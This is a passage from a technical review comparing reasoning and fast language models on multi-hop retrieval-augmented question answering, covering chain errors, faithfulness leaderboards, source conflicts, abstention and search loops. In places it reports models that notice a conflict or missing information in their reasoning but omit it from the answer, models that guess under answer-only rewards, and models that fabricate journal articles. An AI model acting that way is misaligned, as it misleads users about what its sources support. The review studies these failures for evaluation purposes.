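Yadav and colleagues also gave each output two yes/no markers. Coverage records whether the model used all the necessary documents, and overthinking records whether it included unneeded detail from the gold passages or checked the same fact more than twice. A trace that used only A and B but checked Tollan's birthplace three times would count as fully correct and still get the overthinking marker.

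### What the six models got wrong

On 2WikiMultihopQA, most of the models produced fully correct reasoning chains on about 80% of questions. On MuSiQue, the larger models did so on 45% to 65% of questions, and the smaller ones did much worse. Extra hops were the most persistent error across models and datasets. Extra hops early in the chain were associated with more wrong answers than those at the end, probably because by the end the model has already found what it needs.

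Longer chains went wrong more often. The 8B Llama model had fully correct chains on 53% of MuSiQue's two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. Given 53% on two hops, Trivedi and colleagues' formula would predict about 39% on three and 28% on four, so the decline was steeper than the formula predicts. But the samples are tiny. The published percentages are consistent with 30, 19 and 11 questions, in which case the 9% would be a single chain and Claude's "spike" of 45% early irrelevance on four-hop questions would be five chains.

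The structure of the question matters as well as its length. Some 2WikiMultihopQA questions ask whether the directors of two films come from the same country, which takes four documents. All six models produced fully correct chains on 94% to 100% of these questions, but on only 50% to 68% of simpler comparisons, such as which of two people lived longer.

Yadav and colleagues also conclude that even large models struggle to combine evidence, because some chains had the right number of hops but were only partially correct. However, most of these errors are failures to extract evidence, as are most of those labeled "composition failure" in the chemistry study.

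### Right answers from flawed chains

Yadav and colleagues' results contradict their claim that correct answers came "almost exclusively" from fully correct chains. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy but a much lower share of fully correct chains. The difference between these two percentages is the minimum share of all answers that were correct despite an imperfect chain. Even on 2WikiMultihopQA, where accuracy was near-perfect and about 80% of chains were fully correct, that minimum is almost a fifth.

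This is partly because the categories count unnecessary but harmless steps as errors. On questions that required an unstated inference, 37% of R1's chains completed the required hops and then kept going. Real mistakes can be harmless too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which steps depend on which in R1's solutions to AIME mathematics problems and found that the model didn't use most of the erroneous steps to derive its final answer.

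Models may also reach the answer without following the expected chain. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that three recent models had answered correctly, deleted the evidence for one hop and asked again. The models stopped answering correctly in only 27.4% of cases on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. They may have remembered the missing fact, found it elsewhere in the text or followed a surface clue. Without passage A, for example, a model might still pick Skelby because passage B mentions an architecture practice.

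Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and complete false trails leading to other answers. On these questions, deleting the evidence for one hop made the models lose the right answer 94.4% of the time. Comparing traces with the expected chain would be more informative here, because a model that skipped a hop could rarely succeed. On the standard datasets, a model may skip a hop and still answer correctly because the question allows a shortcut.

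### Does overthinking cause wrong answers?

Depending on the model, the overthinking marker appeared on 19.1% to 41.2% of answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, 12.0% to 41.3% on HotpotQA and 36.7% to 61.7% on MuSiQue. Yadav and colleagues call overthinking "a systematic driver of reasoning collapse" and write that it almost always led to a wrong answer on 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. That can't be right for 2WikiMultihopQA, because the models answered nearly every question correctly. They may mean that most wrong answers came with overthinking.

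Even then, hard questions could be causing both. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found evidence of this in other tasks, including mathematics and logic. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 models. Among the text-only models, traces that expressed doubt were right 13.9 percentage points less often than traces that didn't. They then compared several attempts by Qwen3-4B at the same mathematics question. In its thinking version the difference disappeared (+0.6 points), so doubt was mostly a sign that the question was hard. Attempts in which this version corrected itself were right 27 points more often than those in which it didn't.

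A better test is to see whether the model had the right answer and then lost it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each trace after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They distinguish two outcomes once a partial trace has yielded the right answer:

- **Verbose overthinking:** The model reasons on and still ends with the right answer.
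- **Harmful overthinking:** The model reasons on and ends with a wrong one.

On the Halvern question, a model that reads passage C after finding Skelby is overthinking. The overthinking is verbose if the model keeps Skelby as its answer and harmful if it switches to Dunmarsh. On benchmarks that mostly involved images, Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. These rates are probably too high, because asking the model for an answer after every step gives it many chances to guess correctly.

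Verbose overthinking seems to be very common. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens came after they had first reached their eventual answer. The marker that Yadav and colleagues used doesn't separate verbose overthinking from the harmful kind, so their rates can't show how often extra reasoning did damage on multi-hop questions.

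### No fast models for comparison

Yadav and colleagues tested six reasoning models and no fast models, so they can't show that reasoning models "hallucinate more than general purpose language models" or explain why, which was their aim. Fast models might take just as many unnecessary hops when asked to write out their steps, or they might make different mistakes, such as skipping hops.

The closest matched comparison does not support the premise. Among the graphs that Liu and colleagues collected from Qwen3-32B, thinking roughly halved the number of graphs with too many steps and raised the share of required steps the model recovered from 86.3% to 87.8%. However, these graphs are finished plans, so they leave out any detours the model took while thinking.

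Reasoning models correct themselves more often, which can be marked as overthinking. Nyandwi and colleagues found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of responses from the comparison models. But none of their benchmarks involved retrieved passages, and more self-correction doesn't mean more false claims.

### Can a model label the traces?

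Labelling a MuSiQue trace by hand took about four minutes, so Yadav and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. It first listed the hops in a response and then chose a category. They summarise its agreement with the human labels as 50% to 75%, but their detailed results vary more widely:

| Dataset | Agreement with human labels, by model |
|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 73.5% to 92.6% |
| HotpotQA | 65.3% to 76.0% |
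| MuSiQue | 46.6% to 78.3% |

The judge's high agreement with people on 2WikiMultihopQA is weak evidence of its accuracy. About 80% of most models' chains there are fully correct, so a judge that labeled every trace fully correct would agree with people about 80% of the time. Agreement was lower on MuSiQue, where errors are common and the labels would be most useful. The judge's mistakes don't affect the main findings, which rest on the human labels, but they are a reason for caution about results that rely on a model's labels, including GPT-4o-mini's sorting of Qwen3's traces and the failure types in iterative retrieval on chemistry questions.

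### When the trace and the passages disagree

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, directly tested whether the final answer follows the trace or the passages. Suppose passage B gives Tollan's birthplace as Skelby, and the researchers change it to Orrin Bay. The model reads the edited passages and writes a trace that concludes "Orrin Bay". The researchers then restore the original passage and ask for the final answer. "Skelby" means the model followed the passages, while "Orrin Bay" means it followed its trace. They also ran the swap in the other direction.

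They asked for the answer in two ways. In *continuation*, they placed the trace in the model's own thinking block, closed the block and had the model answer at once. In a *separate call*, they turned thinking off and sent a new request containing the question, the trace and the passages, in that order. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the answer followed each source. The remaining answers matched neither source or both.

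| Model and dataset | Continuation: trace | Continuation: passages | Separate call: trace | Separate call: passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 69.4 | 24.0 | 15.9 | 78.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 77.6 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 72.2 | 14.1 | 34.0 | 60.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 82.6 | 11.8 | 31.1 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 75.8 | 9.5 | 27.7 | 59.5 |
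| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 79.8 | 10.7 | 52.3 | 40.7 |

When the models continued from the trace, which is closer to how a reasoning model normally answers, they mostly repeated its conclusion even though the passages in the prompt contradicted it. When they received the trace in a separate call, they usually followed the passages. Much of this difference comes from the order of the text. When Li and colleagues put the passages before the trace in the separate call, the difference shrank by 60% to 91% for Gemma and Qwen, and by less for gpt-oss.

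Telling Qwen3-14B to compare the trace with the passages didn't help. It followed the passages in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts with that instruction and 14.1% without it. But it still had to answer immediately, so it couldn't write out any checking. When Li and colleagues let it write new reasoning and gave it the old trace as notes that might be wrong, it followed the passages in 86.6% of conflicts.

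Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, got a similar result by putting a false statement at the start of the thinking block and letting the model continue. On questions about everyday scenes, ten models still gave the right answer 86% of the time when the evidence was a text description, but only 50% when it was an image. So a reasoning model can often correct an early mistake about a text while it is thinking, but the passages rarely change its answer once it has written a wrong conclusion and stopped thinking.

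Removing distractor passages helps most before the reasoning starts. Li and colleagues removed the distractors from the original MuSiQue passages at different stages. Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% exact match with distractors present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed only before the final answer, and 47.0% when it never saw them.

The traces in this study were short. Qwen3-14B's averaged 68 tokens and came from step-by-step prompting instead of its thinking mode, while gpt-oss ran at low effort. Longer traces may contain more checking, which could change the size of the effect. Li and colleagues also kept only cases where the trace clearly stated its answer, which probably makes traces look more influential than they usually are.

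### What a trace can reveal about an answer

The final answer depends on the trace, mainly on its conclusion. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the last line of the trace lowered exact match by at most 2 points for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. They also tested changes to the trace on four Qwen3 sizes. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with the title of a distractor made 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers wrong, while deleting the step closest to the gold evidence made only 5.4% to 16.3% wrong.

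The earlier steps may still have led the model to its conclusion. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by restarting Qwen3's solutions to mathematics problems 50 times from each step and recording how often the model reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model wrote two sentences saying that there might be an error somewhere. One had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces were better than a simple baseline at identifying the steps that mattered, but fell well short of what was achievable.

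A trace is good evidence of what the model concluded but much weaker evidence of how it got there. If a trace cites passage A and then passage B, the model may have remembered the answer or found it in B alone. A researcher can test whether the model used passage A by deleting or editing it and running the reasoning again from the start. Changing the passage after the trace is finished would mostly test whether the model sticks to its conclusion.

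## Whether answers stay faithful to the sources

A model can give the right answer without any support for it in the retrieved passages. Suppose the retriever finds passage A, which names Ines Tollan as the architect of Halvern Library, but misses passage B, which gives her birthplace. If Tollan were a real person, a model might still answer correctly that she came from Skelby because it learned this in training, but nobody could confirm the answer from the passages. A model can also give a wrong answer that the passages support, for example by repeating a misprint in passage B when that passage is retrieved.

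| What the model does | Answer | Correct? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads A and B | Skelby | Yes | Yes |
| Reads A and remembers the birthplace | Skelby | Yes | No |
| Reads A and a misprinted B | Orrin Bay | No | Yes |
| Takes the town hall's architect for the library's | Dunmarsh | No | No |

Exact match and F1 don't measure whether the sources support an answer, so someone has to compare the answer's claims with the source text. The best-known figures come from summarising a single article, where this comparison is simple because everything in the summary should come from that article.

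### DeepSeek-R1's summaries

In early 2025 Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the fast model DeepSeek-V3 summarise about 1,000 short articles. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports that 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's contained content that the article didn't support. Vectara measured this with its own detector, HHEM, a small model trained only for this job. HHEM scores each summary against its article from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent).

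A follow-up post, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, adds three more pairs:

| Fast model | Rate (%) | Reasoning model | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | o1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 |

The reasoning model did worse in all four pairs, which is the main evidence for the claim that reasoning harms faithfulness. But the difference is only about 9 summaries in a thousand in the OpenAI pair and about 5 in the Google pair. Either could be due to chance, so the claim depends on the results for R1 and QwQ.

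It also depends on the detector. Vectara scored some of the same summaries with the judging method from *FACTS Grounding*, a Google benchmark introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). Here general-purpose language models read the article and the summary and decide whether the article supports it. Vectara used three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), two at a time. These are the hallucination rates in percent:

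| Measure | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 2.99 | 4.37 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 1.99 | 3.09 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| Claude and Gemini | 2.69 | 3.89 | 1.89 | 1.39 |

R1 still produces unfaithful summaries more often than V3 with every pair of judges, but its rate is now about one and a half times V3's instead of almost four times. And o1 does better than GPT-4o with all three pairs, but only by about five summaries in a thousand. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

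### True facts that aren't in the article

R1's typical summary was about as faithful as V3's, with median HHEM scores of 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3. But R1's scores varied far more, so a minority of its summaries must account for its high hallucination rate. Many of those summaries add something true that isn't in the article. For example, R1 correctly called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show, but the article only described the show and named its two hosts. In another summary, R1 wrote "cannabis" where the article mentioned only plants in a "grow house".

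Five people checked 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's:

| Summaries with | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsupported content | 46 | 19 |
| Only a benign addition (absent from the article, but true or reasonable) | 33 | 7 |
| A more serious fault | 13 | 12 |

R1 and V3 made serious errors about equally often in this sample. Vectara chose articles where the detector gave different verdicts on the two models' summaries, so the counts can't give overall error rates. But they suggest that most of R1's extra hallucinations are benign additions, which would also explain the disagreement between the two measures. A language-model judge using the FACTS prompt matched the human labels on 17% of the R1 summaries because it didn't flag benign additions, while HHEM matched them on 88%.

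Adding true facts that aren't in the sources matters more in some uses than in others. It does no harm to tell a newspaper reader that *Rio* is an animated film, but a lawyer who asks what a contract contains needs to know that each statement comes from the contract. Readers also can't tell a true addition from a false one without looking it up. On multi-step questions, the same tendency would lead a model to supply a missing hop from memory, as Chen and colleagues saw Qwen3 do when the passages were irrelevant.

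Vectara also tested whether reasoning itself caused R1's problem. V3's rate fell from 3.9% to 1.5% when the prompt told it to think step by step, and to 3.3% when the prompt included R1's reasoning about the article. So writing out steps doesn't make a model unfaithful, and may help. Vectara concludes that reasoning probably isn't the main cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out the training that made R1 a reasoning model. R1 and V3 share a base model, so something in that training probably made R1 add facts.

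### How far to trust the detectors

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Vectara staff, compared detectors with human labels on FaithBench, a set of summaries of 75 articles. The comparison left out benign and questionable cases and used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector catches and the share of clean ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

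- The open version of HHEM scored 52.6% when it judged whole summaries.
- GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt scored 65.9%.
- FaithJudge, the paper's own method, scored 84.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge.

FaithJudge shows a judge model other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them, and then has it check whether a new summary is faithful to the article. It caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose only fault was a benign addition.

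HHEM looks excellent in Vectara's check and close to useless here, for two reasons. FaithBench selected articles on which detectors, including HHEM, disagreed, so they are unusually hard for it. Vectara's check also counted benign additions as errors, while this test excluded them. A hallucination rate therefore means little without knowing whether true additions count, and R1's 14.3% mostly measures how often it adds something.

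### Newer leaderboards

In late 2025, Vectara replaced its leaderboard with a harder one that uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara prompts models to summarize each article without inferring anything or using their own knowledge. It counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5 on the commercial version of HHEM, and it excludes refusals.

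Reasoning models again did badly. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large had slightly higher rates. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of thinking, because the models differ in many other ways. The ban on inference may also penalize a model for drawing a sound conclusion from the article.

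Google's results look quite different. FACTS Grounding asks for long answers based on a supplied document. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, it has 1,719 tasks, and language-model judges check whether an answer is eligible and then whether the document supports it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report these scores from a second version with improved judges:

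| Model | Type | Grounding score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Fast | 45.6 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 29.3 |

On FACTS, some of OpenAI's reasoning models score higher than its fast model GPT-4.1 and others score lower, by far more than the margins of error of 2 to 3 points. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 score near the top, although Vectara's detector flags more than a tenth of their summaries. The results may differ partly because an answer has to be useful as well as grounded to do well on FACTS, while a bland summary that repeats a few sentences of the article passes Vectara's test.

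These rankings rarely include the same model with thinking both on and off. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* does so for two models, scoring how well each avoids false statements and departures from its instructions or sources. Turning thinking on raised Qwen 3's overall score from 63 to 65 and lowered Grok 3's from 60 to 53. The effect was not consistent across the two models, and the overall score measures general knowledge as well as faithfulness.

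FaithJudge's leaderboard is closer to this report's question than the others because, as Tamber and colleagues explain, it covers question answering from supplied text as well as summaries. But even its tasks are quite different from multi-step question answering. A model summarising one article doesn't have to plan, reject distractors or link facts across documents. Its summary also makes many claims that could be unsupported, while a short answer such as "Skelby" makes only one. A model that adds unsupported details to summaries might still answer short questions faithfully, and one that summarises faithfully might fill in a missing step from memory when answering a multi-step question.

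### When the passages contradict the model's memory

In the summaries, R1 added facts to a text that was silent about them. A harder case arises when the text contradicts what the model remembers. (Passages can also contradict each other, but then the model has evidence for both sides in front of it.)

A high rate of following the passages is good only if the passages are reliable or the user wants to know what they contain. If the model's training data is old and the passage is a recent news report, the passage is probably right. But in the HotpotQA question about Buddy Hield's team, the passages are out of date. A model whose training data covers his move can give either the outdated answer in the passages or the current one, which no passage supports.

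R1 and V3 are almost identical in how faithfully they follow sources. In April 2025, researchers gave both models 100 questions, each paired in turn with a correct, a false and an irrelevant passage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the false and irrelevant passages.

| Passage | Response counted | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The passage's answer | 69% | 70% |
| False | The passage's false answer | 78% | 78% |
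| Irrelevant | "I don't know" or similar | 93% | 94% |

So although R1 added facts to summaries, it was no more likely than V3 to give an answer that contradicted a passage. Its reasoning trace did show the conflict. When a false passage placed Oslo on the Arctic Circle, the trace included the points that Oslo lies far to the south and that the passage might be mistaken. R1 still answered "Oslo" because the question came with that passage, and the answer didn't mention the doubt.

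Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight model settings, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on and off. There were 200 questions about famous and obscure subjects, each with a document that gave a wrong answer. Each setting produced about 600 responses, and the number that followed the false document was:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
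|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 286 | 298 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 284 | 262 |

The changes are small and go in opposite directions. A third of the prompts told the model to answer only from the document, so following it was correct, and the models did so about 98% of the time. With those prompts excluded, thinking reduced the number of Claude's answers that followed the document from roughly 90 to 65 out of 400. That drop may be a real benefit or just chance, and Gemini showed nothing similar.

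Thinking doesn't seem to make models better at judging sources either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude models and a Qwen model, with and without thinking, on sources containing valid or impossible statistics. Impossible statistics didn't noticeably lower any model's trust in a source in either mode, but a methodical writing style raised it.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

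The Oslo answer was misleading mainly because R1 left out its doubts. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models do this. They took exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models could reliably answer, and had a language model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer. The five models had to choose an answer and justify it in two to four sentences.

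On these questions, the models usually chose the document's false answer. Across all the datasets in the test, only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, while Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it far more often in its justifications. A hidden reasoning trace may therefore contain a warning that the user needed, but a model may have noticed the conflict even if its trace doesn't mention it.

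Luo and colleagues describe two ways models accept a false document. In silent adoption, which was more common, the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, it mentions the conflict but follows the document anyway. Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they flagged a conflict, but flagging may not be the cause, since an implausible document makes both more likely. In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, where users would most need the warning.

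All five models ran in one mode each, so the results show how reasoning models handle conflicts, not whether fast models would do better.

### Declining to answer

If the retriever misses passage B and the model doesn't know where Tollan was born, the faithful response is to say that the passages don't give her birthplace. Training that rewards only correct final answers discourages this response. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so even a poor guess scores higher on average.

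Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, suspect that this kind of reward damages a model's ability to decline. They compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning with the fast models they came from:

- DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B
- s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B

On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning versions declined 24% less often on average than the non-reasoning versions. Giving s1.1 more tokens to think made it more accurate on answerable maths and science questions, but no better at declining, and sometimes worse. Its reasoning traces often included doubts that were missing from its final answers. A prompt describing when not to answer helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

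The 24% is an average over the benchmark's 20 datasets, most of which have little to do with retrieved text. They include maths problems with missing numbers, moral dilemmas and questions with false premises. Some datasets supply passages, including SQuAD 2.0, QASPER (questions about scientific papers) and a version of MuSiQue. Both reasoning models were also trained to imitate other models' traces, which may affect them differently from full reinforcement learning.

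*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) later found a similar pattern when it compared reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning models were worse at declining to answer, relative to how well they answered, and they wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

These models sometimes do notice that information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still not state this in their answers. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) proposes a remedy called Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model must first decide whether the text is sufficient for an answer. If it isn't, the model must decline before further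 reasoning can lead to a guess.

### Thirteen models with thinking on and off

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is the most relevant test for RAG. Its questions are built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood in March 2025. For 300 questions, the answer appears only on pages created later. One of these asks how much protection copper horse armour gives. The retriever returns five passages, which in this case list the leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, so they look relevant but lack the answer. Another 700 questions have answers in the older pages.

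Thirteen models ran in both modes. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly admitted that they lacked the answer, and their accuracy on the answerable ones, with thinking off → on:

| Model | Correctly declined (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7 → 62.9 | 60.1 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0 → 63.4 | 64.4 → 68.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.0 → 59.2 | 65.0 → 67.5 |
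| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 44.7 → 60.5 | 64.3 → 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.3 → 52.0 | 66.2 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 51.7 → 58.0 | 68.4 → 71.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0 → 15.6 | 77.2 → 76.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 46.3 → 38.9 | 75.0 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 41.7 → 32.2 | 75.6 → 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 80.7 → 73.7 | 69.3 → 69.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 → 65.0 | 69.5 → 72.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.7 → 52.8 | 64.8 → 72.4 |
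| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 → 73.7 | 56.8 → 69.7 |

Thinking lowered the rate of correct refusals by about 1 point on average, but the effect differed between model families. Five of the six Qwen3 models correctly refused more often with thinking on, by 6 to 28 points, and the sixth didn't change. All seven models from other families, including the newer Qwen3.5, did so less often. Results from Qwen3 alone, which is the only family tested in many of the on/off comparisons on multi-step questions, would therefore suggest that thinking makes models more careful.

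Thinking may have failed to help on MultiHop-RAG because the model declined to answer where a lucky guess would have scored. The Qwen3 14B result here fits that explanation, but the 32B result does not, because the 32B model declined equally often with and without thinking.

Some of the declines in the table are hard to interpret. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions, against 96.0% with it on, so part of its high refusal rate came from refusing too often in general. The Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens while thinking, and Thakur and colleagues left those cases out. Judging by the error range for the 35B model, only about 160 of its 300 answers counted, so its two modes are hard to compare.

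The results also depend on what counts as declining to answer. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour isn't a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because an item missing from old pages may exist by the time someone asks about it. Without retrieval, thinking made 8 of the 13 models decline significantly less often and none more often, largely because it replaced admissions of ignorance with premise denials. Counting premise denials as declining changes those results. The prompt also didn't warn the models that the game might contain newer items. Such a warning might have prevented many of these replies.

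When a model has no suitable answer, reasoning can also lead it to invent one that fits the request. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for journal articles on topics that researchers mostly publish at conferences. The prompt supplied no text to draw on and gave no option to decline. With little or no reasoning, the models broke the journal-only requirement in 66% to 75% of cases, usually by naming real conference papers. With reasoning, they broke it in only 13% to 26%, but they more often relabelled a conference paper as a journal article or made up an article.

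In DeclineCraft, letting models search further made them worse at refusing unanswerable questions. Across all 40 combinations of model and thinking mode, giving the models five passages raised the average rate of correct refusals from 17.1% to 56.4%, but letting them request up to two more rounds of passages lowered it to 46.4%. The extra rounds barely changed accuracy on answerable questions, which went from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI reasoning model, correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

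## Models that run their own searches

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers or a fixed retriever chose the passages, so every model read the same text. A model that runs its own searches also decides what it will read. Poudel and colleagues describe this as a cycle of planning, querying, retrieving, integrating the results, verifying and stopping. On the Halvern question, a good run would look like this:

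1. The model works out that it needs the architect's name before it can look for a birthplace.
2. It searches for "architect of Halvern Library" and gets passages A and C.
3. It reads A and takes the name Ines Tollan.
4. It checks what is still missing, searches for "Ines Tollan birthplace" and gets passage B.
5. It has both facts, so it stops and answers "Skelby".

Suppose that in step 3 the model picks Paul Destry from passage C instead. Its next query will be about Destry, and it may never see passage B. A model that had all three passages from the start could still notice the mistake and go back to B. A fixed retriever gives every model the same chance of getting all the needed passages, but when a model runs its own searches, that chance depends on its queries. Good reasoning can therefore help the model find better evidence as well as interpret it.

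Reasoning models may also have a smaller advantage when models run their own searches. In the chemistry study, the fast models nearly caught up once they searched in rounds, probably because the loop made them write out their steps.

### IRCoT: one sentence, one search

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) introduced IRCoT, a simple version of the loop, almost two years before the first reasoning models. One of its examples asks in which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. Searching with the question as the query finds a page about the coaster that doesn't name the country. The model has to learn that Mack Rides built it and then search for Mack Rides.

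IRCoT works as follows:

1. The system searches with the question itself and collects a few paragraphs.
2. The model reads them and writes one sentence of reasoning, such as "Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides." If it writes more, the software discards the rest.
3. The system uses that sentence as the next query and adds the results to the collection, up to 15 paragraphs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model writes "answer is" or reaches eight steps.
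5. The model answers the question afresh from everything collected.

With GPT-3, IRCoT found 11.3 percentage points more of the gold paragraphs than a single search on HotpotQA, 22.6 more on 2WikiMultihopQA and 12.5 more on MuSiQue. Answer F1 rose by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1 points. On a fourth dataset, IIRC, IRCoT found 21 points more of the gold paragraphs, but the answers didn't improve, probably because GPT-3 could already answer many of the questions without them. Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, did better with IRCoT than GPT-3 did with a single search, even though GPT-3 is 58 times as large.

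So fast models can benefit from a search loop, but IRCoT leaves them few decisions. It searches after every sentence, whether or not the model needs more information, and uses the model's last sentence as the query.

### Search-o1: searching in the middle of a thought

In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) let QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, decide when to search. When the model is unsure of a fact, it writes a query between special markers in its chain of reasoning. The software then pauses the model, runs a Bing search and fetches the pages. Whole pages would add too much text to the chain, so the same model reads them in a separate call, along with the query and the reasoning so far, and writes a short extract. The software inserts only the extract into the chain, and the model resumes.

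Li and colleagues also tested a simpler loop without the separate reading step, in which the model sees ten search snippets and chooses which pages to open. They ran it with QwQ and with a fast model of the same size, Qwen2.5-32B, which they prompted to reason step by step. This is the closest thing in the paper to a fair test of reasoning against fast models. Scores are exact-match percentages. Bamboogle has 125 multi-hop questions that Google answered incorrectly.

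| Set-up | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, fast model | 38.6 | 31.6 | 10.4 | 52.0 | 33.2 |
| One search, reasoning model | 34.2 | 35.6 | 10.6 | 55.2 | 33.9 |
| Plain loop, fast model | 44.6 | 55.4 | 13.0 | 54.4 | 41.9 |
| Plain loop, reasoning model | 43.0 | 58.4 | 13.6 | 52.0 | 41.8 |
| Search-o1, reasoning model | 45.2 | 58.0 | 16.6 | 56.0 | 44.0 |

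In the plain loop the two models tie, with each winning on two datasets. The rounding of the scores suggests that the three larger datasets had 500 questions each. If so, the biggest difference is 15 questions. Searching on demand helped the fast model by 8.7 points and the reasoning model by 7.9 on these datasets, although Li and colleagues write that it helps reasoning models reach their potential on complex questions.

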